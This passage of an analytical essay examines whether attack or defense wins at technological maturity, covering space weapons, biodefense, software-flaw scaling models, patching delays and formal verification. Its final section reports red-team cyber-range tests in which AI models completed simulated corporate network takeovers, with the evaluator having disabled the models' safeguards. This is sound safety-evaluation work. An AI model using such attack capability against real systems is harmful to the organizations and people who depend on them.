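The critique points out that because laser beams spread, mirrors a thousand kilometers wide, the size it attributes to Millidge, could never focus a beam on a spot a few hundred kilometers across in another galaxy. It says the laser would need an array 10^14 to 10^15 meters wide, but its own formula gives a much smaller figure. In that formula, the radius of the spot is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror or array. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer, the array would need to be about 10^11 meters wide. That is 100,000 times wider than the mirrors, but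 only about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A civilization that surrounds stars with solar collectors could plausibly build such an array, so the laser remains a threat to any target that doesn't move.

According to the critique, emitters scattered across a galaxy also couldn't coordinate during a battle, because their signals would take thousands of years to travel between them. This delay is a serious problem for anyone chasing a moving target, but it wouldn't prevent a surprise attack on a star, which the attacker could schedule long in advance.

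A third objection is that deflecting a projectile takes much more than a small push. The critique considers a projectile of a billion kilograms at 0.9 of light speed, first seen one light-hour away, and estimates that pushing it 100 kilometers off course would take 10^20 joules. It assumes the push has the whole flight time of 4,000 seconds to take effect, but only 400 seconds remain when light from the projectile first reaches the target. A laser fired immediately from the target would meet the projectile about 190 seconds later, leaving about 210 seconds, so the push has to be 19 times as strong. If the energy rises in proportion, the push takes about 2 × 10^21 joules. The projectile carries about 1.2 × 10^26 joules, so the defender still uses only a sixty-thousandth of the energy the attacker used.

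That margin is large enough to allow for a lot of error in the estimate, but it applies only to projectiles the defender has detected. Detection is the weaker part of the case, and a determined attacker would focus its effort there.

Other objections limit the result without reversing it. Ships could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between galaxies, though the sail would glow. Scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, so dispersal doesn't hide a population. It still makes the habitats hard to hit from another galaxy, but a projectile with heat sensors could home in on them. According to the critique, black holes also wouldn't work as shields, because their gravity focuses light behind them, but the defender doesn't need them.

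The critique's last objection is that the argument is circular because it assumes two equal sides. This goes too far, since two equal sides could also be in a world where whoever shoots first wins, but the assumption does limit the conclusion. A galaxy-wide civilization might have a hundred billion times the energy of a settlement around one star, which would easily overwhelm a defensive advantage of 60,000 to one. Wiblin accepts that a young or careless civilization could suffer badly.

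He also describes what may be an attacker's best option, which is to slip a self-replicating probe into the defender's galaxy and build weapons there. This would remove the attacker's long delays. Wiblin thinks defenders could destroy such probes with a monitoring system that works almost perfectly, even under heavy bombardment. The physics of lasers and projectiles doesn't show that they could do this, and the probe is more like the robots Freitas studied than like the other weapons.

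### Conclusions that depend on empty space

Nearly all of the defender's advantages in this war come from distance. The attacker's information is out of date, its projectiles take a long time to arrive, and a small push makes them miss. Wiblin says none of this protects humanity now, because everyone lives on one planet whose orbit an enemy could predict for billions of years. He thinks people could almost certainly place backups of civilization on random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years.

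No two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometers, or 0.07 light-seconds, apart. Countries get about half an hour's warning of a long-range missile only because the missile is slow compared with light. A missile that misses one neighborhood may land on another. People also share air, food and computer networks with their attackers, so a pathogen or malicious software can reach them without crossing empty space.

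Even in space, distance doesn't help people who stay on planets. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, argues that war between space powers would favor surprise. Asteroids could strike planets from many directions, fortifications would be useless, and the victims might not know whom to blame. Branwen compares this with the early Cold War, when a first strike was tempting because attacks could come everywhere at once, each would be devastating, and nobody could block them or see them in time to respond.

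Branwen and Millidge reach opposite conclusions partly because they consider different targets. A planet can't dodge an attack, while a population scattered over billions of habitats can survive the loss of many of them. The mature balance may therefore depend on where people choose to live, since a civilization with every technology needed for dispersal could still keep most of its members on a few planets.

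The intergalactic result is also hard to apply to a choice of security architecture because that choice mainly concerns attackers inside the civilization. Two galaxies could be safe from each other even if a single resident of a habitat could kill everybody else aboard. Dispersal would limit the damage, since losing one habitat in a billion is far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the population. It would help less against a pathogen that travels with visitors or a flaw in software that every habitat runs.

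### Could biology favor defense?

Biology is a harder test because attacker and defender live close together and the weapon copies itself. Nielsen's list of proposed technical fixes includes hardening cities to the standard of the most secure biological laboratories. Nielsen also refers to Carl Shulman's essay *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), which argues that extensions of existing technology could make biology strongly favor defense.

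His first measure is genetic sequencing. Laboratories can already sequence all the DNA and RNA in a sewage sample, including material from unknown organisms. If costs keep falling, sequencing could run continuously in individual buildings, for instance on the water that condenses in their air conditioning. Early detection makes isolation practical. In the Italian town of Vò, where everyone was tested for COVID-19, 3 percent of residents were infected at first, 0.3 percent ten days later, and eventually none.

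The second is to keep pathogens away from people with physical barriers, filters and sterilization. Laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, use the same methods to keep pathogens in. Shulman puts their cost at $700 to $1,200 per square foot, about what a home costs in San Francisco. Robots could do jobs that would otherwise expose people to infection, and could quickly build more protection in an emergency.

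At the low end of that price, housing eight billion people with the 100 square feet each that Shulman gives for India would cost roughly $560 trillion. That is about five times what the world produces in a year, and it excludes farms and workplaces. Shulman thinks that mass production would cut the price several times over and that advanced AI and robotics could raise total wealth by orders of magnitude. In a world a hundred times richer, even the full price would be about 5 percent of one year's output. Such housing is a reasonable floor for defense once technology matures, but it would not protect anyone during the transition.

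The barriers can stop nearly every epidemic even if each lets some transmission through. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect ten more. An outbreak then shrinks once protection blocks over 90 percent of transmission. Two independent measures that each block 70 percent are enough, because together they let through only 9 percent, so each case leads to 0.9 new ones on average. This protection could fail against a pathogen that gets past both measures for the same reason, because the measures would no longer be independent.

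Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, reached a much gloomier conclusion about present-day biology. Casey Aveggio and three colleagues identified five asymmetries in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). As *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the report, four of them favor the attacker:

- **Speed.** Pathogens multiply exponentially, while vaccines take time to discover, test, approve, make and distribute.
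- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and defending against it costs billions, indefinitely.
- **Threat surface.** More than 1,500 human pathogens are known and many more variants are possible. The attacker chooses one, along with the time and place.
- **Tolerance for failure.** Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, but a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.

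The fifth asymmetry, access to tools and knowledge, favors defenders because they can work openly and have more money. RAND expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more widely available.

With Shulman's measures, speed would matter less if barriers were in place before the attack. The number of possible pathogens would also matter less, because a filter that removes small particles works on all of them, whatever their genes. The attacker's cost advantage would remain, but the defender could use the same filter against repeated attacks without paying again. Shulman's case deals least well with the asymmetry in tolerance for failure. Attackers can keep looking for a badly maintained building, and the defense then depends on whether sensors and isolation stop the outbreak before it reaches other buildings.

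RAND's report describes the balance today and Shulman describes what it could become, so both could be right. He thinks it plausible that biotechnology at its limits will overwhelmingly favor the defender, but says that this isn't guaranteed and that the risk may rise in the meantime. He also learned from COVID-19 how much testing and isolation vary between countries. His argument shows that a strong defense is physically possible and might become affordable, but not that people would build and maintain it.

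### The channel missing from the list

All of these arguments begin with a list of attack channels, and nobody can show that such a list is complete. On Nielsen's planet covered in magnesium sand, for example, the inhabitants could have worked out correct limits for every weapon they knew, including projectiles and pathogens, and concluded that defense wins. They would have left fire off their list because they had never seen a fire.

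Expertise doesn't reliably fill the gap. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and had long experience with naval weapons. Leahy said the atomic bomb would "never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." His knowledge of chemical explosives was presumably sound, but it didn't apply to a chain reaction in uranium. The designers of Castle Bravo made a similar but smaller mistake when they treated one form of lithium as inert.

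Nielsen accepts that the Earth's long history is some evidence that no common substance could set off a planetary disaster, since such a substance would presumably have done so already. But Nielsen points out that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, and an attacker who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

The list would in any case be impossibly long because, as Nielsen stresses, the vulnerable world hypothesis covers all possible future technologies. It also covers their combinations, since fire is much less dangerous in a society with firefighters and fire-resistant materials. The laws of physics alone don't determine every danger, because some depend on accidents of history, such as a population's immunity to a pathogen.

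He therefore thinks the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way. A cheap device that destroyed civilization would refute the belief in a friendly world, but it wouldn't show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The question also matters most before anyone has run such a test. He thinks evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, however.

Showing that either defense or offense wins in the mature balance requires accounting for attacks or defenses nobody has thought of. Showing that defense wins requires an adequate defense against every possible attack, while showing that offense wins requires only one attack but also proof that no possible defense would stop it. Listing more attacks and defenses doesn't solve this problem, because the list could still omit one that overturns the conclusion.

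### What bounds can still do

One way around the problem is to look for what all weapons of some type must have in common, instead of listing weapons. Freitas did this with heat, and stored energy is another candidate. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet might not have imagined fire, but with enough chemistry they could have calculated that magnesium reacting with carbon dioxide releases about 17 megajoules per kilogram, roughly four times the energy of the same mass of TNT. They would then have known they were living on an enormous store of energy, and could have asked what might release it. The 1942 calculation about igniting the atmosphere was a check of this type.

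A search for physical limits on attack has to include energy that the attacker doesn't supply. Nielsen estimates that electricity equal to one kiloton of TNT would cost around $50,000. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including development. The bomb can cost less than the same energy bought as electricity because its energy was already stored in atomic nuclei. A pathogen likewise gets its energy and materials from its victims. Limits on what an attacker can launch are therefore a good guide to the threat from projectiles but a poor guide to the threat from anything that needs only a trigger.

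An inventory of stored energy can show where to look for possible attacks, but not whether anything can trigger the energy's release. It is also limited by the physics known when it is made. An inventory from 1930 could have listed the energy inside uranium but not the chain reaction that releases it. Any such inventory would also leave out attacks that use very little energy, such as a change to the software that runs a power grid.

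Defenders can apply the same idea to what they want to protect. An attacker can choose from countless possible pathogens, but any of them must enter a sealed building with the air, water, food, other objects or a person. This list is short enough to check, and it stays the same when somebody designs a new virus. *The Four Pillars* uses this reasoning to argue for protective equipment, physical barriers with sterilization, early-warning systems that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. It cites the Soviet weapons program, which developed a strain of plague resistant to more than 15 kinds of antibiotics, as a reason not to prepare for one pathogen at a time. Similar concerns led a RAND team that included one of Aveggio's co-authors to study physical protection. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) warn that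 advances in biology may remove barriers that now keep malicious people from engineering pathogens.

The argument from physical limits best fits filters and sterilization. If a filter catches nearly all particles in the size range that can carry a virus, genetic engineering won't get the virus through. This bounds what an unlimited number of unknown weapons can do, which is also why such defenses are attractive as hedges. The argument fits rapid countermeasures least well, since doctors have to learn something about a pathogen before they can treat it.

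The bound covers only one kind of attack. Someone could still break the filter, bribe the person who maintains it, infect a resident outside or destroy the crops that feed the building. Some of these routes are much easier to monitor than a genome, but defending against them takes guards, inspections and spare parts, and an attacker with enough force could overcome those defenses. The bound shows that a new pathogen alone won't defeat the building's protections, but the estimate must also include the cost of protecting the building from everything else.

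## Modeling how the balance changes as capabilities grow

Physical limits cap what attackers and defenders could ever do, but they don't show how the balance changes as both sides get more of what they already have, such as soldiers, drones or programs that search software for flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of this growth. In its models of ground invasions and of software flaws, more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If that pattern continued to the limits of technology, we would have reason to expect the mature balance to favor defense.

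### New kinds of force and more of the same

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between introducing a new form of force and adding more of an existing one. The first dreadnoughts, the big battleships of the early twentieth century, introduced a new form of force, which Britain and Germany then expanded by racing to build more of them.

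New forms of force are especially hard to predict because armies work out the tactics for them partly by trial and error. Growth in the amount of existing forces may follow more regular patterns, but it can still change who wins. A wall along a whole border gives much more than twice the protection of a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall. France never extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

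The cost ratio can also change with scale. An attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses may need more or less than $6 million to overcome $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann allow for this by fixing what the defender has spent, so their ratio describes only that level of spending. A ratio measured today is therefore a weak guide to a much richer civilization, even if nobody invents anything in the meantime. A mature civilization will also have new kinds of weapons, so a scaling model can answer only part of the question.

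### A ground invasion

In the invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the border, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. The attacking troops need to outnumber the defenders there (a common rule of thumb is three to one), but if too many crowd into one place, they get in each other's way and become an easy target for artillery.

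Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten possible points of attack, where the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage. Each point has room for one division. If each side has one division, the defender can put only a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses a fifth of it, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two divisions, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 gets through again, and with five each, nothing does, because half a division at every point is enough to stop a full one.

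They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The Normandy landings of 1944 show part of the mechanism. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. If both sides had had much larger armies, Germany might have been able to hold all the sites comfortably. The model ignores reinforcements and differences in terrain, but a much more complex 1991 model, with several dozen parameters, produced the same pattern.

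### Hidden flaws in software

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, both sides search the same software. If both find a flaw, the defender fixes it, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed.

Suppose the software has *V* flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker finds a given flaw with probability *p* and the defender misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so both things happen with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Adding this up over all the flaws gives

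expected usable flaws = *Vp*(1 − *p*)

The number is highest when each side finds half the flaws. Before that point, the two sides seldom find the same flaws, and after it, the defender has found most of them. The table uses an illustrative program with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
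| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | about 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | about 10% |

Whether defense is winning depends on whether an attacker needs many usable flaws or only one. When the share of flaws each side finds rises from 50 to 90 percent, the expected number of usable flaws falls by almost two-thirds, but the chance that there is at least one barely changes. At 99 percent, each flaw has a 0.99 percent chance of being usable, so the chance that none of the 100 is usable is 0.9901^100, or 37 percent. Larger software needs an even more complete search. With 10,000 flaws, each side would have to find about 99.999 percent of them before the chance of a usable one fell to 10 percent.

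The cost ratio is misleading here too, because someone extrapolating from it would think defense was hopeless until the defender had found almost every flaw. If the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker has to find only two to expect one that still works. Assuming that every discovery costs the same, the ratio is 2/50, or 0.04. Once the defender has found 90, the attacker needs ten, and the ratio is still only 0.11. At 99 the attacker must find all 100, and once the defender has found them all, no amount of searching is enough.

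The formula also assumes that the two sides are equally good at searching. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the biggest investors in AI tend to get new capabilities first and could use them to find flaws before others can exploit those flaws with weaker models. If the defender finds 99 percent of the flaws and the attacker only 10 percent, the expected number of usable flaws falls from one to 0.1. But they note that smaller actors catch up when performance nears a ceiling. A mature civilization is near the ceiling by definition, so a head start helps mainly during the transition.

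### Which attack channels fit the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point of attack can hold it. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find points with much weaker coverage. And the attack does real harm unless it fails at every point.

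Missile defense probably breaks the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. Then 4 percent of the missiles get through, or four out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000. If both sides fire more but keep the same ratio of interceptors to missiles, the attacker benefits. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the air around the ship with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill the air this way because they can hover and coordinate, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

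They leave pathogens to future work. Whether defenses against pathogens fit the pattern seems to depend on what the defender tries to cover. Filters and sterilization might fit because they have to cover only the few ways into a sealed building, while vaccines would have to cover every possible pathogen.

### When both sides find the same flaws

The software formula assumes that the attacker and defender search for flaws independently. Automated tools may instead lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. Suppose each side has found 50 of 100 flaws. If the searches are independent, the defender has found 25 of the attacker's 50, and the attacker can still use the other 25. If similar tools have led the defender to 40 of the attacker's 50, the attacker can still use only ten.

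Research that predates current AI tools suggests that attackers seldom rediscovered flaws that defenders had found, although Garfinkel and Dafoe call the evidence inconclusive. Some flaws have stayed hidden for a long time. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* describes a severe flaw that OpenAI and a team of researchers discovered in PHP, a widely used programming language, where it had been since 2014.

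An attacker who knew which tools the defender used could deliberately search in different ways. In the worst case, the two sides' findings would overlap as little as possible, and the attacker would have 50 usable flaws when each side finds half, ten when each finds 90 percent, and one when each finds 99 percent. The attacker can never have more usable flaws than the defender missed, so overlap matters a lot when each side finds about half of the flaws and very little when each finds nearly all of them.

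### New code

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found 271 in the Firefox browser. Steve Gibson argues on the podcast network TWiT that these were old mistakes, and that fixing them clears a backlog that won't come back, provided AI checks new code before its release.

The proviso matters because developers keep changing their software. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are increasing security debt, the pile of weaknesses that developers have yet to fix. Even a defender who eventually finds everything will always have some flaws open. The average number is the rate at which new flaws appear times how long each stays open. If, for illustration, developers introduce 1,000 flaws a year and each stays open for 10 days, then

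1,000 × 10/365 ≈ 27

are open at any time. An attacker might know of none of them, so 27 is an upper limit on what is usable. But getting the chance that any flaw is open down to about 10 percent would mean closing each one within an hour, or else introducing only about four a year. At that point it is probably easier to prevent flaws than to chase them.

### Slow patching

Slow patching does more damage to the model, because a flaw that both sides have found is harmless only after somebody fixes it. Let *f* be the share of the defender's discoveries that it fixes before an attacker can use them. The formula becomes

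expected usable flaws = *Vp*(1 − *fp*)

If *f* is 1, this is the original model. If *f* is one half or less, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, so the phase that favors defense never arrives. With 100 flaws and *f* at one half, raising *p* from 50 to 99 percent increases the expected number of usable flaws from about 38 to 50.

Recent evidence suggests that fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan thousands of open-source projects. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the projects concerned and knew of patches for 97, or 6 percent, according to its own count, quoted in a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project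 Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of patches odd and objects that Anthropic hasn't released the details. Timing may partly explain the number, since the industry's convention gives developers 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

A later scan had a better result. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* reports that Microsoft and GitHub searched six open-source projects in November 2026 and found 9,791 possible problems. After removing duplicates, sorting the rest automatically and having experts check them, they sent the developers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. The developers had fixed 55 of them by November 15. Both counts are snapshots of unfinished work on different flaws, so neither gives the value of *f*. But careful filtering and ready-made patches plausibly help, because people still have to review each report.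 The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer tool used by many applications, stopped accepting security reports for most of July because they needed a rest.

AI might remove this bottleneck by writing the patches, but only if they work. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of research on AI-generated patches. If the figure in the title holds generally and nobody catches the failures, *f* would be at most one half, the value at which the defensive phase disappears. Human review or better testing would raise *f*.

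A patch can also help attackers before it protects users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a released version. Anyone can read the fix while people still run the flawed version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, leaving less time to patch.

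Then everyone who runs the software has to install the update. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari) reports research cited by IBM and Red Hat in which serious flaws took about 55 days to fix on average. At that speed, the earlier example would have 150 flaws open instead of 27. IBM and Red Hat also imagine a flaw in one Java component that affects 285,000 applications. Fixing each application separately would take 20 hours, for a total of 5.7 million engineering hours and a cost of $712.5 million, while an attacker might need to write only one exploit.

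A mature civilization could presumably automate most of this work, so today's delays alone shouldn't count for much. But patching also depends on institutions, because even the best technology doesn't raise *f* for an organization that hasn't installed it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* discusses these "trailing-edge" organizations and notes that users of technical services often have enough homegrown software to need their own security investments.

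### What the software model omits

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defense, nine that it favors offense, and 48 other claims about its character, and asks how AI might change each one. He concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer and describes his individual assessments as preliminary.

Lohn agrees with the model's central point. He writes that expert AI attackers won't necessarily have an advantage, because that relies on there being many new exploits to discover, and defenders working at the scale of AI might fix most of them. His survey also includes mechanisms that the model omits, some of which help the defender. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behavior. Suppose an attack needs a usable flaw in each of three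 independent programs, and each program has a 63 percent chance of having one, as in the earlier table. The chance that all three do is then only 25 percent. Defenders can also keep backups and manual controls that limit the damage.

Other mechanisms help the attacker. AI could increase the number of attempts, so that attackers breach even well-defended targets more often. Flaws in hardware can be difficult to patch, and AI may increase the amount of software to attack. AI defenders may also be vulnerable, since attackers can trick or corrupt them. This last possibility undermines the scaling model's assumption that more defense leaves the number of flaws unchanged. If each new layer of defensive software brings its own flaws, *V* grows with the defender's investment, and saturation may never occur.

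### What a proof can guarantee

In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code meets this specification, so they don't need to search for flaws. The proof covers every input it describes, not just the ones somebody tested. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, not even a superhuman attacker can make the program violate the specification. This guarantee is the closest software comes to a physical limit, and Lohn suggests AI could help defenders verify more systems.

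An attacker would next target the assumptions behind a proof. Lohn's example is the assumption that the hardware is reliable. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change data stored in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A proof that treats memory as stable is still valid, but it doesn't protect a computer with a chip vulnerable to Rowhammer.

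The specification can also be wrong. A verified program for a power grid will carry out a destructive command from someone with a stolen password unless the specification forbids that command. Proofs about software don't stop bribery or sabotage either. Defenders gain because, in Lohn's words, they can focus on "the smaller job of protecting the assumptions". How much smaller depends on the system, since guarding one machine in a locked room is easy compared with guarding a billion phones.

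### Simulations and wargames

Simple formulas leave out timing and reactions. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has a single round in which both sides commit everything. They suspect that more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth. A simulation can follow many rounds. For example, if volunteers can fix 100 flaws a month and new AI tools raise valid reports from 80 to 120 a month, the backlog grows by 20 every month. After a year, 240 reports are waiting, and a new one won't be fixed for more than two months. The formula with a constant 10-day delay leaves out this growing wait.

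Wargames put people in charge of the decisions. Players may bluff, panic or combine weapons in a way that the designers never considered, so a game can reveal strategies that nobody wrote into it. But an umpire or a rulebook still decides whether a move works. If the rules give a filter a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a pathogen, a thousand games can show what people do with such a filter, and none of them can show that the real figure is 90 percent. (Cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practicing attacks, partly avoid this problem because real software determines the result.)

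The same applies to even a detailed computer simulation. Running the Castle Bravo calculation a million times with slightly different inputs would have produced a narrow range of yields. That narrow range would have inspired misplaced confidence, because every run would have left out the same lithium reaction.

The US nuclear stockpile is the best case for trusting simulation in place of testing. The United States halted explosive nuclear tests in 1992, after 1,054 tests. Its weapons laboratories instead use a program called stockpile stewardship, which combines computer simulation with inspections of aging weapons and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

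Scientists have some trust in those simulations because they could compare them with measurements from real explosions, including surprises like Castle Bravo. The laboratories also ask a fairly narrow question, whether weapons closely related to designs that worked decades ago still work. Someone modeling the mature balance has no measurements of it to compare with, and the weapons may be unlike any that exist now. Data on patching delays or on how often two tools find the same flaw can calibrate parts of a model, but can't show that the parts fit together correctly at maturity or that none is missing.

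### Reporting how much the answer depends on assumptions

An analyst should report both a best estimate and the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion. The next table changes one assumption of the software model at a time, again starting from 100 flaws, and gives the expected number that an attacker could use.

| Assumption | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% | Each side finds 99% |
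|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| As little overlap as possible | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten times as many flaws | 250 | 90 | 10 |
| Defender fixes 90% of its discoveries in time | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| Defender fixes 50% of its discoveries in time | 38 | 50 | 50 |

Changing the overlap or the number of flaws alters the size of the problem, but better searching still eventually helps the defender. Only the last row reverses this trend. The useful result to report is therefore that defenders gain from further progress only if more than half of the flaws they find are fixed in time. Researchers can then study patching without knowing the exact number of flaws.

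Changing one assumption at a time can hide the effect of bad combinations, so the report should include those too. For example, ten times as many flaws and a 50 percent fix rate would leave about 500 usable flaws when each side finds 99 percent. The report should also give the source of each input, since a measured patching time deserves more trust than a guess about superhuman attackers. Even inputs that sound measurable can be very uncertain. Lohn mentions earlier work in which estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation varied by six orders of magnitude. If a model depends on such a number, giving results for the whole range is more honest than giving them for an average.

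None of this accounts for mechanisms that the model omits. The analyst can compare models with different structures, such as one in which defensive software adds new flaws, and should then estimate the chance that something missing from all of them would reverse the result. If that chance is 20 percent, the analyst should be at most 80 percent confident in the result, even if changing the inputs barely affects it.

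## Red-teaming and tests on safe substitutes

A model of the offense-defense balance depends on accurate inputs, and researchers can measure some of them without building a weapon. They can run a stand-in test, which is an experiment on a harmless or contained substitute for the dangerous thing. For example, a red team, a group that plays the attacker to test a defense, can attack a copy of a company's network instead of the real one.

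### Designing a stand-in test

Most attacks take several steps, and a good test examines one that is both uncertain and important to the answer. For sealed buildings meant to protect people from pathogens, engineers know how well a new air filter works, but much less about how a whole building performs against an attacker after five years of ordinary maintenance.

The researchers then replace the dangerous part with something that shares the property that matters. For a filter, that property is mostly particle size, so a harmless powder can replace a virus. The same powder would be useless in a test of vaccines, which depend on how the immune system responds. If the researchers are wrong about which property matters, the results won't reveal the mistake.

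Before starting a test, analysts should write down which results would change their estimate, and by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such buildings would stop enough attacks to meet the threshold. The test has a 90 percent chance of going well if they would, and a 30 percent chance if they wouldn't. A good result should then raise the analyst's confidence to 75 percent, and a bad one should lower it to about 12 percent. If the test had a 90 percent chance of going well in either case, the result wouldn't change the estimate, so there would be no point in running the test. Fixing the numbers in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

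The test should also be fair to both sides. One team gets a budget and tries to bring the powder inside by any route, while a maintenance crew of ordinary competence runs the building. Both teams then study the results, improve their methods and try again. If only the attackers can improve, offense will seem to be gaining regardless of the true balance.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Software suits this kind of test because a copy of a program has the same flaws as the original. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for such tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours,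 although its paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, puts the time at 14 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

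Nobody was defending either network, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI's next results came from Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. It published the results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026),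 and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but still no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that helped the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' own protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The result may still be an underestimate, since AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the attack.

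Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

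A test on real products produced a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation that the security company carried out with OpenAI on current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges but none in the hardest category, although it scored 100 percent on Zero Energy. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Such percentages depend heavily on the targets the testers choose, so they are not estimates of the chance that an attack on a typical organization would succeed.

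### Adding a defender

Tests on an unmonitored network miss one of the attacker's main weaknesses, the risk of being detected. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI attackers on several ranges and found that they could get past some defenses but left warning signs in the process. Those signs help the defender only if somebody notices them and responds.

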